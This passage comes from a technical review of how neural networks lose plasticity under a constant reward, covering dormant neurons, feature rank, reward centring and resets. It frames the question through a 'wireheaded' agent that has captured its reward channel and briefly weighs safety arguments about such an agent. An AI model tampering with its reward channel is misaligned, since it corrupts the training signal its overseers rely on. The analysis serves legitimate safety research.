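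However, the pretraining targets were random values plus an offset, so the networks still had to tell images apart, which a pinned reward does not require. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of a large target, but not the effect of a target that is the same for every image. The networks also had to fit the whole offset at once, starting with an error of up to about 32, whereas under a pinned reward the target rises by at most 1 per refresh. Klein and colleagues describe two ways large average targets may cause harm: the network may store the offset in its features, and large errors may produce large gradients that inflate the weights. The second effect should be weak when the target rises gradually. The extent of the first depends on where the network stores the constant.

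### Where the network stores the constant

The output bias is the natural way to fit a constant offset, since it adds the same number to every output, but Lyle and colleagues found that their networks barely used it. The bias did not grow consistently as the offset rose, while the features grew by several orders of magnitude. The largest singular value of the feature matrix was around 10³ for targets centred on zero and around 10⁸ for targets centred on 100, the ceiling for γ = 0.99. The researchers then kept only the feature direction belonging to that singular value and passed it through the final layer. The output was nearly the same for every image, so this direction was acting as a bias.

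A pinned-reward agent is likely to store much of its constant in the features, even though a cleaner solution exists, because Adam limits how fast the bias can grow. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the error is. The DQN settings in *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) use a learning rate of 0.0000625 and 2,000 updates between refreshes, so the bias can rise by about 0.125 per refresh, while the target rises by almost 1 per refresh early on. Over the 460 refreshes that the target takes to reach 99, the bias could supply at most about 58. The features and final weights would have to supply the rest, and they can move the output much faster because hundreds of them change at once.

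A small example shows why this slows later learning. Suppose a network has two features and no output bias. The first feature is 100 in both state A and state B. The second is +1 in A and −1 in B, so only it distinguishes the two states. With output weights of 1 and 0, the network outputs 100 in both states. The feature-rank measure divides the feature matrix by the square root of the number of states, which gives singular values of 100 and 1, so the rank is still 2.

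If the loss is half the average squared error, its curvature along each feature is the square of that feature's scaled singular value, which here gives 10,000 and 1. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves. Where it is high, gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting, and it uses the same step size where the curvature is low. With a step size of 1/10,000, the first weight reaches its best value in one step, while the error in the second shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step. Halving that error takes about 6,900 steps, and reducing it to one per cent of its initial value takes about 46,000.

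If the targets then change to 101 in A and 99 in B, the second weight has to move from 0 to 1. If they change to +1 and −1 instead, the first weight also has to fall from 1 to 0, which takes a single extra adjustment. The second weight's change is the slow part in both cases, which is consistent with the experiment, where keeping the offset did not help the network. After a probe task of 2,000 steps, 82 per cent of the error in the second weight would remain, compared with less than 1 per cent after 50,000 steps.

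If the output bias had represented the constant, it would have behaved like a feature equal to 1 in every state. Both curvatures would then be 1, and with a step size of 1 the network could fit either set of new targets in one step.

The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the *condition number*, and features with a large condition number are *ill-conditioned*. Adam can reduce the problem by giving each weight its own step size, and it would solve the problem in the example because the constant sits in one feature. But if the same information were spread over both features, with values of 71.4 and 70.0 in state A and 70.0 and 71.4 in state B, the scaled singular values would still be about 100 and 1. The two weights would now have equal curvature, so Adam would give them equal step sizes and the slow direction would stay slow. Real networks spread the constant over many features,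 and Lyle and colleagues used Adam when they measured the harm.

Nearly parallel features also make training less selective. An update to the final weights for one state follows that state's feature vector, so it pushes the outputs for all the other states in the same direction. The 2024 paper shows this in a network trained for only a few hundred steps on targets with a large average.

### Layer normalization and weight decay

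*Layer normalization* rescales the sums entering a layer's units, separately for each input, to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the units. This limits how large the features can become. In the offset experiment it only partly reduced the harm, and it helped least when the new targets were centred on zero. The smaller singular values still shrank relative to the largest.

The remedy is partial because it limits the length of a feature vector but not how much of that length lies along one direction. A vector of length 10 can have a shared part of 9.9995 and a distinguishing part of 0.1, a ratio of about 100 to 1, as in the two-state example.

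The image-labelling agents behaved similarly. At γ = 0.99, neither layer normalization nor a penalty on large weights was enough on its own to prevent plasticity loss. In a longer run of 500,000 steps, agents trained on squared error without either protection soon did no better than random guessing on the probe task. Agents that combined both protections with the classification loss described below did much better, and some ended up fitting new targets better than at the start of training.

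*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* applies the offset result to runaway value estimates in robot-control tasks, and treats them as one cause of severe plasticity loss. Its probe targets are the network's own output for each input plus a random disturbance, so a large offset does not affect the starting error. In the hardest tasks with noisy observations, runaway estimates caused more failures than gradual plasticity loss did. Under a constant reward of 1, value estimates stop rising at 1/(1 − γ), so this evidence applies to their rise only by analogy.

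### Values as classes

Another approach is the *two-hot* method, in which the network doesn't have to output a large number. It has one output for each whole number in the range of possible values, which is −100 to 100 for γ = 0.99. A softmax converts the outputs into probabilities, and the value estimate is the average of the whole numbers weighted by those probabilities. A target of 62.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 62 and 0.3 on 63. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and target probabilities.

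To put 99 per cent of the probability on one of 201 grid points, the network has to make the output for that point about 9.9 larger than the others. On the grid of 2,001 points needed for γ = 0.999, the difference has to be about 12.2. For the same change, an ordinary network would need to raise its output from 100 to 1,000.

In the image-labelling task, two-hot targets appeared to remove the plasticity loss entirely at γ = 0.99, but they failed at γ = 0, where there is no offset. Lyle and colleagues attribute the failure to *saturation* of the softmax, meaning that almost all the probability sits on one output. The targets at γ = 0 are exactly 0 or 1, and both are grid points, so no finite lead is large enough and training keeps increasing it. When the targets change, almost all the probability is on the wrong output and the loss jumps. *Label smoothing*, which mixes a small uniform share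 into every target, fixed this. With a share of 0.1 on 201 points, the ideal lead is about 7.5, and a larger lead would increase the loss.

A pinned reward should eventually produce the same problem at γ = 0.99. The value's ceiling, 100, is a grid point, so a two-hot target there puts all the probability on a single output. The successful test ended before the value got that high, since 50,000 steps with a refresh every 500 or 5,000 allow at most 100 refreshes and a value of about 63. The tenfold longer run had time to reach the ceiling with the faster refreshes, but all its classification agents used label smoothing. Plain two-hot targets may therefore protect a network while the value is rising but not after it levels off.

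Smoothing pulls a value of 100 down to 90 because the uniform share averages zero, so the agent has to correct for this shrinkage. If the agent bootstrapped from the uncorrected value, the reduction would compound at every refresh and cap the value at about 8.3.

Farebrother and colleagues repeated the offset experiment with a moving target. Each network learned five sets of random CIFAR-10 targets in turn, with offsets of 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 and 5,000 steps for each, and results were averaged over 30 runs. This is closer than the original experiment to the way targets climb under a constant reward, although each jump is at least eight times the largest rise under a constant reward of 1. The network trained with squared error became slower at fitting new targets. With two-hot targets, the error settled at about the same level whatever the offset. HL-Gauss, a related method that spreads each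 target over about six neighbouring grid points in a bell shape, did better still. The spreading has a similar effect to label smoothing.

Protection against offsets does not guarantee a better agent. Across 60 Atari games, two-hot agents scored lower than agents trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss agents scored higher than both. Most of the HL-Gauss advantage disappeared when the agent only had to estimate, from stored data, the value of the fixed policy that had collected the data. The advantage therefore came partly from handling a changing policy. When every action earns the same reward, changes in the policy do not affect the target.

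The grid also has to be wide enough. The Atari agents used one from −10 to 10. With a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target would pass 10 after 11 refreshes, and the agent would clip every target from then on to the last grid point.

In *XQC*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) measured the curvature directly, training each of 12 value network designs five times on a task in which a simulated dog learns to trot. Cross-entropy gave much smaller condition numbers than squared error. *Batch normalization*, which centres and rescales each unit over a batch of inputs, gave smaller ones than layer normalization, and designs with lower condition numbers tended to score higher. Subtracting each unit's average removes what all inputs share, which would include a stored constant. Lyle and colleagues had found that batch normalization interfered with learning in Atari, but Palenicek and colleagues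 avoided such trouble by computing its statistics over current and next steps together. The dog's rewards vary, however, so the study does not show how these designs would perform with a large constant.

### Taking the constant out of the target

The most direct remedy is to subtract the constant from the rewards the network learns from. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from every reward. The method builds on an old result that splits a state's value into a constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and a part that depends on the state. In the paper's example, an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three moves and 0 on the others. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centring, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

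With a constant reward of 1, the estimated average approaches 1 and the centred reward approaches 0. The agent then trains on a target of 0, and the offset disappears for any γ. The features can still collapse, because the simplified model of bootstrapping predicts that they shrink to zero when the target is zero. The estimate of the average also has to be accurate, since an error of 0.01 leaves an offset of 1 at γ = 0.99 and of 10 at γ = 0.999.

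Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centring on simulated robots and Atari games. Without centring, all the standard algorithms performed poorly when γ was large or when the same constant was added to every reward. Centring removed the effect of the added constant and made performance decline much less sharply as γ approached 1. However, the tasks had varying rewards, and the researchers did not measure plasticity. Centring is also limited to tasks without an end, because adding a constant to every reward in a task with episodes changes how much a longer episode is worth.

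Pop-Art, the method in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), normalises the targets rather than the rewards. It learns a shift and a scale, trains the network on (target − shift)/scale, and converts the output back. Whenever the shift or scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network so that its converted outputs stay the same. With a constant reward, the shift would approach 100, and the features would no longer need to represent the constant.

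The scale causes a different problem, because the method divides by the target's spread and a constant target has none. The Pop-Art agents in *Return-based Scaling* kept the scale from falling below 0.001. At that limit, a value error of 0.01 becomes an error of 10 in the network's training target, so the small fluctuations left on a plateau would turn into large updates. Subtracting the shift and leaving the scale at 1 would be safer for a constant reward.

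## Dormant neurons under moving and fixed targets

Centring the reward means a network doesn't have to store a large number, but its neurons can still become dormant. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons become dormant while an agent learns and tested what increases the number. They concluded that the main cause is moving targets. A pinned reward gives the network a fixed target for most of the run, which seems good for its plasticity.

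### The dormancy score

The score compares a neuron with the rest of its layer:

score = average activation of the neuron / average activation of all neurons in its layer

Both averages use absolute values and run over a batch of inputs. A neuron is *τ-dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0, a neuron is dormant only if it outputs zero for every input in the batch. In a layer of four neurons with average activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the layer average is 1, so the scores are also 3, 1, 0 and 0, and half the layer is dormant at that threshold. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study the causes of dormancy and mostly τ = 0.1 to test a remedy.

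Because the score is relative, it can mislead when the target is constant. Dividing every activation in a layer by 1,000 leaves all the scores unchanged, so the score does not detect features that all shrink by the same factor. It can also count active neurons as dormant when the features store a large constant. Suppose four neurons each have an average activation of 1, and one of them grows to 400 to produce most of a value of 100. The layer average rises to 100.75, and the other three scores fall to about 0.01. At τ = 0.1 these three neurons count as dormant, although their outputs have not changed.

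The score also doesn't measure how much a neuron's output varies across inputs. A neuron that outputs 5 for every input scores the same as one whose outputs range evenly from 0 to 10, but only the second helps the network tell inputs apart.

### What makes neurons go dormant

The share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN agents learned Atari games. Sokar and colleagues saw the same rise in a more data-efficient Atari agent and in soft actor-critic agents that controlled simulated robots.

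To find out why, they first trained a network on a supervised task, classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. The share of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed correct throughout. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the share rose, with a sharp jump at each shuffle.

As an agent's policy improves, it encounters different situations, so its inputs change during training as well as its targets. DQN trained on a fixed set of stored experience, which keeps the inputs from shifting, still developed dormant neurons. When fixed random targets then replaced the bootstrapped ones, dormancy declined. These results are the paper's strongest evidence that moving targets contribute more to dormancy than changing inputs do.

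Neurons that went dormant mostly stayed dormant. Deleting them during training did not change the agents' scores on Atari or the robot tasks, so the agents were neither using these neurons nor about to use them again. If dormancy does any harm, it reduces the network's capacity to learn something later.

DQN normally makes one update for every four steps in the game. As the researchers raised this to two updates per step, training more on the same data, the share of dormant neurons grew and performance dropped. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original value reduced that share, but it remained high.

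They also tested whether a network with many dormant neurons can still learn something new. They took a network trained on the game DemonAttack with one update per step, which leaves many neurons dormant, and trained it to copy the outputs of a better agent. A fresh network improved steadily on this task, while the used network got worse and more of its neurons went dormant. But the two networks also differed in other ways. The used network's weights had already been trained on 40 million frames of play, and its outputs started from learned values instead of near zero. The result shows that a heavily trained DQN network learns badly, but it doesn't show that dormancy is the reason.

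### Recycling dormant neurons

ReDo, the remedy in the same paper, checks every layer at regular intervals, every 1,000 steps in the Atari experiments. It gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron starts responding to inputs again, but it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. If τ is 0, recycling itself doesn't change the output.

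The main test used 17 Atari games with five runs each. Ordinary DQN's performance collapsed when the number of updates per step went up, while DQN with ReDo scored higher. With one update per step, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic resets of the last layer, which performed about equally well. Making the network two or four times wider helped only a little, and the share of dormant neurons was similar at every width. Recycling random neurons or the most active ones, instead of dormant ones, made performance collapse.

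The gains did not extend to soft actor-critic on four robot tasks, where ReDo matched the unmodified agent. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the standard networks are larger than these tasks need. With half-width networks on one task, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it, a difference smaller than the reported spread.

ReDo should behave differently on the plateau of a pinned-reward run. The error there is close to zero, so a recycled neuron's outgoing weights would stay near zero, and its incoming weights would stay close to their new random values until the reward changed. The network would then have varied features to build on. But if it represented the constant reward with a few very active neurons, ReDo with τ = 0.1 might also treat useful neurons as dormant and erase their features.

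### The three phases compared

If moving targets make neurons dormant, training on a constant reward should produce dormant neurons mainly while the value targets are rising or falling, and few while they are steady.

| Phase | What the targets do | Closest experiment | Likely effect on dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Rise by at most 1 per refresh, almost equally for all inputs | Shuffled labels, but far gentler | Small rise |
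| Plateau | Stay fixed, the same for all inputs | Fixed labels, but without their variety | No further rise, little recovery |
| Drop | Fall, and start to differ between inputs | Shuffled labels | Rise, perhaps large |

Climbing value targets should cause fairly mild plasticity loss. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 images, replacing between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time while keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing all the labels at once caused the most plasticity loss, and replacing 1 per cent at a time caused very little. When value targets climb, every target moves slightly instead of a few moving a lot, but gradual change is probably less harmful in this case too.

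The drop in the targets is harder to classify. If the reward fell to 0 in every state, the targets would fall back along the path they rose, but repairing the reward also forces the network to distinguish between inputs again. The optimizer can make such a change much more destructive than its size suggests.

Sokar and colleagues' fixed targets varied across inputs, so their results need not conflict with the collapse that Lyle and colleagues saw in games with almost no reward. Their fixed labels divided photographs into ten classes, and their fixed random targets differed from input to input. A network can fit a constant target without telling inputs apart, but it must tell them apart to fit these targets, which makes more neurons useful. Its errors also keep changing the weights until it has fitted the targets.

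This difference also affects whether dormant neurons can recover. A dormant ReLU can become active again only if the layers below it change its inputs. With varied labels, the remaining errors keep changing those layers. In the 2024 work, the number of dead units rose sharply just after the labels were reshuffled, and some recovered as the network began to fit the new labels. On the plateau, the errors are nearly zero and the layers below barely change. Most neurons that were dormant when the plateau began, whether from the earlier task or the climb, would therefore still be dormant at its end.

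The two lines of research also measured different things, and feature rank and dormancy can move in opposite directions. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Pushing a ReLU's bias further below zero makes the unit fire for fewer inputs, which makes the features of different inputs less alike and can raise their rank. It also brings the unit closer to never firing. So a network could have few dormant neurons and still give every state nearly the same features, which the model of bootstrapping predicts for a constant reward.

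Language models can lose plasticity even when their training distribution stays fixed. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. They periodically tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese, and all the models eventually got worse at it. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. They also found plasticity loss when the mix of languages did not change during training. No single quantity they measured, including dormant units, explained the loss. However, ordinary text is very different from a constant target, and a language model's error never reaches zero, so its weights keep changing, while those of a wireheaded agent on a plateau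 may not.

### Is dormancy a cause or a symptom?

ReDo is stronger evidence than a correlation that dormant neurons hurt performance, because it replaces them and performance improves. But a threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0, so part of the gain came from replacing neurons that were still slightly active. Any method of adding fresh weights without disturbing the output might help, whatever was wrong with the old neurons.

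In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested the causal claim in another way. They trained 128 DQN agents to label images, varying the images (MNIST or CIFAR-10), the optimizer, the random seed and the reward rule. Every 5,000 steps, they measured plasticity on ten probe tasks. They also recorded the size and rank of the weights, the feature rank and the number of inactive units. They reasoned that a property that causes plasticity loss should correlate with it in every task.

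Weight size, weight rank, feature rank and inactive units were all weakly correlated with plasticity, and each correlation was positive in at least one task and negative in another. The sign for weight size and weight rank depended on which images the agent saw, while the sign for feature rank and inactive units depended on how the task gave rewards. Because changing the reward structure can reverse these correlations, the Atari results may not carry over to constant rewards, which are an extreme case of such a change.

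In the example the researchers plotted, the networks' learning curves became flatter as the agent's training went on, so the networks were learning more slowly. This also fits poorly with a simple loss of capacity. If most of a network's neurons were permanently lost, one might expect its error on a new task to fall quickly and then get stuck at a high level.

However, a change of sign doesn't prove that a property is harmless. The 2024 paper gives weight size as an example. Large weights can make training unstable, but a network whose units have all gone silent passes no gradient back, so its weights stop growing. Its weights are modest even though it has lost its plasticity. Comparing it with a healthy network whose weights are still growing would suggest that large weights are good for learning. Comparisons could mislead about dormancy in the same way if it is one of several causes of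 plasticity loss. The researchers concluded in 2024 that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, and that blocking one can leave the others active.

### Units that are always on

One mechanism of plasticity loss identified in 2024 is the *linearized unit*, also called a zombie unit. A ReLU's output bends at the point where the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, turns positive. If that sum is positive for every input the unit receives, the unit just outputs the sum. For example, if the inputs run from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) bends in the middle of the range, while ReLU(x + 5) equals x + 5 throughout. If a layer has only units of the second kind, any weighted sum of their outputs is a straight line, so it can't fit a target that is high in the middle and low at both ends.

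Unlike a dead unit, a linearized one can still learn, and it may become nonlinear again if its incoming weights change enough. But a network with too many linearized units can represent only simple functions. If every unit is either dead or linearized, the whole network computes a linear function of its inputs. Lyle and colleagues found sudden increases in linearized units just after a change of labels, in networks with several types of activation function. So switching to a *leaky ReLU*, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum, prevents dead units but not linearized ones.

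The dormancy score cannot detect linearized units, because they are active on every input and usually score high. This matters for a constant reward because networks tend to store a large constant in their features, and a unit that supplies part of it for every input will usually be positive for every input. After a long climb, a network might therefore have few dormant neurons and many linearized ones. No one has reported counts of either for a constant reward.

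### What predicts plasticity

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that dormancy is an unreliable guide on its own, but they still use it. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots using value networks with layer normalization and residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it). Dormancy stayed low in small networks but rose in very large ones, unless a random share of the weights was removed before training. Periodic resets improved the large networks that kept all their weights but not those with weights removed, so in this case dormancy did track whether a network needed repair. But the gradients in the large networks had also shrunk, so dormancy was not the only possible explanation.

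Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that the activation-based dormancy score is less reliable in networks with residual connections and normalization. Residual connections mix the outputs of several branches, and normalization rescales a neuron's output along with its layer. On a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk, ReDo missed neurons that had stopped learning and reset many that were learning well. Their alternative, GraMa, uses the same formula with gradient sizes in place of activations. Resets based on GraMa did as well as ReDo in simple networks and better in complex ones.

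*Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of groups of agents that learn together, also found that a different criterion for choosing neurons worked better than dormancy. Using the new criterion in ReDo and a related method improved both, and using dormancy in the paper's own method made that method worse.

Gradient scores also have a weakness when the target is constant. On the plateau, the error is near zero, so every neuron's gradient is tiny, and GraMa would rank neurons based on gradients from the small remaining error. A neuron that doesn't help predict 100 might be one the agent needs after the reward is repaired. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a neuron has truly lost plasticity only if both its output and its gradient are zero. But when the error is zero, all gradients are zero, so this test only checks whether the output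 is zero.

In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) compared pairs of networks and found a counterexample for each of six common indicators of trainability. Keeping many directions of curvature in the loss is supposed to be a healthy sign, but one network with weight decay did so while its accuracy fell to about 0.1. Another network with a similarly stable number of directions stayed at about 0.65. Two signals together predicted failure better. One compares the learning rate with the noise in the gradients, and the other compares it with how erratically the curvature changes. Lowering each layer's learning rate to stay within a limit that combines both signals kept networks learning through a series of 40 random-label tasks.

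*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) measured how well indicators predict plasticity. It compared pairs of copies of a network, saved throughout a long series of tasks, and checked whether an indicator picked the copy that would reduce its error more on a new task. Guessing would be right half the time. The share of active neurons picked the better learner in 67 per cent of pairs on a regression problem, and in 35 per cent on MNIST digits with scrambled pixels (for a single training step), where the copy with fewer active neurons was usually the better learner. The effective rank of the features was more accurate, at 70 and 86 per cent.

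The paper also proves that a network whose features have a high rank can still fail to learn a new target. In one construction with 1,000 inputs, the features have an effective rank of 998, but gradient descent never changes any weight because the new target depends only on a difference that the features do not contain. Similarly, after a plateau, a network might keep most of its feature directions but lack the few that the repaired reward depends on.

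The best predictor was a score called *optimization readiness*, which was right in 99 and 91 per cent of pairs:

readiness = (|g|² / L) × |g|² / (|g|² + V)

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is the average gradient, and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches. The first factor is high if the gradient is large relative to the remaining error, and the second is high if the gradient points in a similar direction across batches. The dead-unit network without an output bias has a gradient of zero, so its readiness is also zero.

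Readiness depends on the new task, so a researcher can't compute it for a wireheaded agent without guessing what reward will follow the repair. Computing it on the plateau's target instead would be a mistake. If the dead-unit network has an output bias and outputs 99.9 for every input, the gradient on the bias is large relative to the error and consistent across batches. The network's readiness would be high, although it can only learn a different constant.

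## Primacy bias and overtraining on narrow experience

Dormancy, feature rank and readiness describe a network at one moment. A constant reward also affects the network's training history, giving it many updates on experience that hardly varies. Researchers have studied this kind of overtraining mostly at the start of learning, when an agent has seen little of its environment.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". A network overfits when it matches particular examples so closely that it performs badly on others. The name comes from psychology, where experiments found that people give too much weight to what they learn first.

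A replay buffer makes the problem worse. If an agent stores all its experience and draws examples at random, it trains most on the oldest ones because they have been in the buffer longest. After a million steps, an agent that draws 256 examples per step will have trained about 1,770 times on the experience from step 1,000 and about 180 times on the experience from step 500,000.

### A hundred data points, a hundred thousand updates

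To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) agents on quadruped-run, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot must run. One agent trained as usual, with one update per step. The other collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them, which the researchers call *heavy priming*, then trained as usual. After almost a million new data points, the primed agent still had not recovered. A penalty on large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

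An agent that acts badly also collects poor data, so its failure could come from the data or from the network. To find out which, the researchers took a SAC agent that made nine updates per step and performed poorly on the same task, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the old network had been unable to use them. However, the failing agent had not gone through heavy priming, so the experiment does not show whether the primed agent's data would have been good enough.

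### Fresh weights, old data

The remedy in the same paper is the *reset*. At fixed intervals, the agent gives the last few layers of its networks new random weights, keeps its replay buffer, and immediately resumes normal training. How much to reset depends on the agent. SAC's networks are small, so the researchers reset them completely every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which learns to control robots from images, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval. For SPR, an Atari agent that also learns to predict its own future features, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps.

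| Agent | Benchmark | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k (26 games) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | DeepMind Control (10 tasks) | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control (19 tasks) | 569 | 762 |

Atari scores are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the runs, using the best settings the researchers found for that agent. SPR's plain average rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that gain came from one game, Up N Down.

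The benefit of resets depends on how many updates the agent makes per step. At 32 updates per step, SAC scored 651 with resets and 301 without. At the usual one update per step, resets lowered the score from 500 to 401.

Resets work because the agent keeps its replay buffer. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Agents that kept the buffer often regained their previous performance within a few thousand steps. Resetting to the original initial weights worked about as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not simply a bad initialization.

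A reset does not stop old data from dominating the replay buffer. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that SAC agents with resets remained biased towards early experience. In a small experiment, sampling old data less often and adding new layers to the critics after each reset reduced this bias.

### Did the primed agents really overfit?

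Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, 2024) repeated the priming experiment on an easier task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 data points and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. Agents primed with more updates took longer to start learning, but they usually recovered eventually.

They also found that the value estimates had grown far too large during priming, even for states and actions in the data, which a network that had merely overfitted would have estimated accurately. They attribute this to the critic bootstrapping from actions that are not in the data. It overestimates some of them, training raises its other estimates to match, and momentum in the Adam optimiser speeds up the growth. When they kept the policy close to the recorded actions during priming, the estimates grew much less.

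*Output feature normalization* stopped the growth completely. It divides each of the critic's feature vectors by its length, so that only the final layer sets the scale of the values. An agent with this change began to learn as soon as priming ended, without a reset. Runaway values cannot be the whole explanation, because resetting the normalized agent's networks still improved its scores at 32 updates per step.

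Klein and colleagues report in their survey that research has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable causes, such as dead units, growing weights and falling feature rank. This shift does not invalidate the experiments with primed agents, but it makes it doubtful that "overfitting" is the right name for what went wrong.

The explanation also affects what to expect from a constant reward. If repetition itself causes the damage, a plateau lasting millions of steps would be about the worst training a network could get. If exploding estimates cause it, the size of the errors matters more than the number of updates, and the errors on a plateau are tiny.

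### How a wireheaded agent differs

A wireheaded agent that makes one update per step matches the primed agent's 100,000 updates within 100,000 steps of capturing its reward. Most of those updates are spent raising its value estimate. SAC's target network moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at every update, usually 0.5 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate that starts at 0 and fits its targets exactly needs about 92,000 updates to reach 99, and later updates change it very little.

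The primed agent was fitting varied targets from a few data points, and its errors grew as its estimates diverged. A wireheaded agent differs because its target is bounded and is the same for every data point.

The ceiling holds only if the network estimates the value of unfamiliar actions accurately. Suppose it overestimates the value of the actions it would choose next by 0.5 per cent, relative to the actions in its data. Its estimate then settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 1.005), or about 198, instead of 100. If the overestimate is more than about 1 per cent, the estimate never settles. A constant target should gradually remove such differences because it pushes all estimates towards the same number, but only experiments can show whether it does so quickly enough.

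A wireheaded agent may still have varied experience, even though its reward is constant. When all actions have the same value, SAC's entropy bonus makes the agent act randomly, so it may visit many different states. An agent that stays beside its reward channel to guard it would visit far fewer.

One of Nikishin and colleagues' examples is closer to training on a constant target than heavy priming is. In a task where an agent must swing up a pole and gets a reward only near the goal, DrQ often ended up with near-zero returns. The researchers examined the buffer of one such run and found that the agent had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts. It failed to learn from these rewards, whereas an agent with resets learned an almost optimal policy. A wireheaded agent might fail in the same way after its reward channel is repaired. But unlike the pole-swinging agent, which was never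 competent, it may have been very good at its task before the reward became constant.

The timing of the constant-reward stretch may matter as much as its length. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 study of agents with noisy sensors and motors, tracked the critic's plasticity over a million steps on two difficult robot tasks and found that the loss was strongest very early. In agents that reset every 200,000 steps, plasticity fell again after each reset, but by less each time, until the loss was negligible.

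A reset network's weights are as new as the first network's were, so fresh weights cannot explain why the first drop was the worst. The more likely reason is that the later networks learned from a fuller buffer that a better policy had helped to collect. If so, an agent that captures its reward late should be better protected than one that captures it at the start, at least while the buffer holds its earlier experience. DrQ keeps only the latest 100,000 steps, so that protection would soon run out. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, SAC kept everything, and old rewards in the buffer would also stop the target from becoming constant.

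However, on walker-run, the easiest task in the noise study, agents with noisy sensors kept more plasticity than agents without noise. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the noise prevented agents from settling early on simple behaviour that goes with low plasticity. Few tasks are simpler than predicting the same number for every input, so by this reasoning a plateau might be harmful even without large errors.

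Primacy bias could even help a wireheaded agent keep its skills, because its earliest experience was the useful kind. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in networks trained with reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining. They first trained small networks to recognise digits, with some digits much rarer than others. The more uneven the mix, the longer the networks later took to learn the rare digits from rewards, and the fewer of their weights changed.

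The researchers found similar inertia in four published language models trained on rewards from automatically checked answers. A linear approximation around each model's starting weights reproduced its behaviour almost exactly, which means its internal features had barely changed. The approximation failed badly for two models trained on example answers.

This is only weak reassurance for a wireheaded agent, because the inertia has limits. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512, it gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones. A constant reward also provides no incentive to keep any skill, and it could last far longer than 2,048 steps.

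### Resets on a plateau

A scheduled reset does not depend on the reward, so an agent that replaces all its weights every 200,000 steps would do so even when the reward is constant. Any loss of plasticity would then last at most one interval, which would be a problem for any safety argument that relies on the agent becoming unable to relearn. Agents that reset only their later layers are less certain to recover, because features that have become nearly identical in earlier layers would survive the reset.

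If the agent's buffer holds only the maximum reward, a reset would make it lose its skills. The reset network would learn that every state is worth 100 and nothing about the original task. The agent could learn the task again after a repair, but it would have to start from scratch.

Klein and colleagues describe a gentler version, the *soft reset*, which mixes old and new weights:

new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × random weights

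With α at 0.8, the network keeps 80 per cent of each old weight. If α is too high, the reset does not restore plasticity, and if it is too low, the network loses what it has learned. Most recent reset methods are designed to avoid this trade-off.

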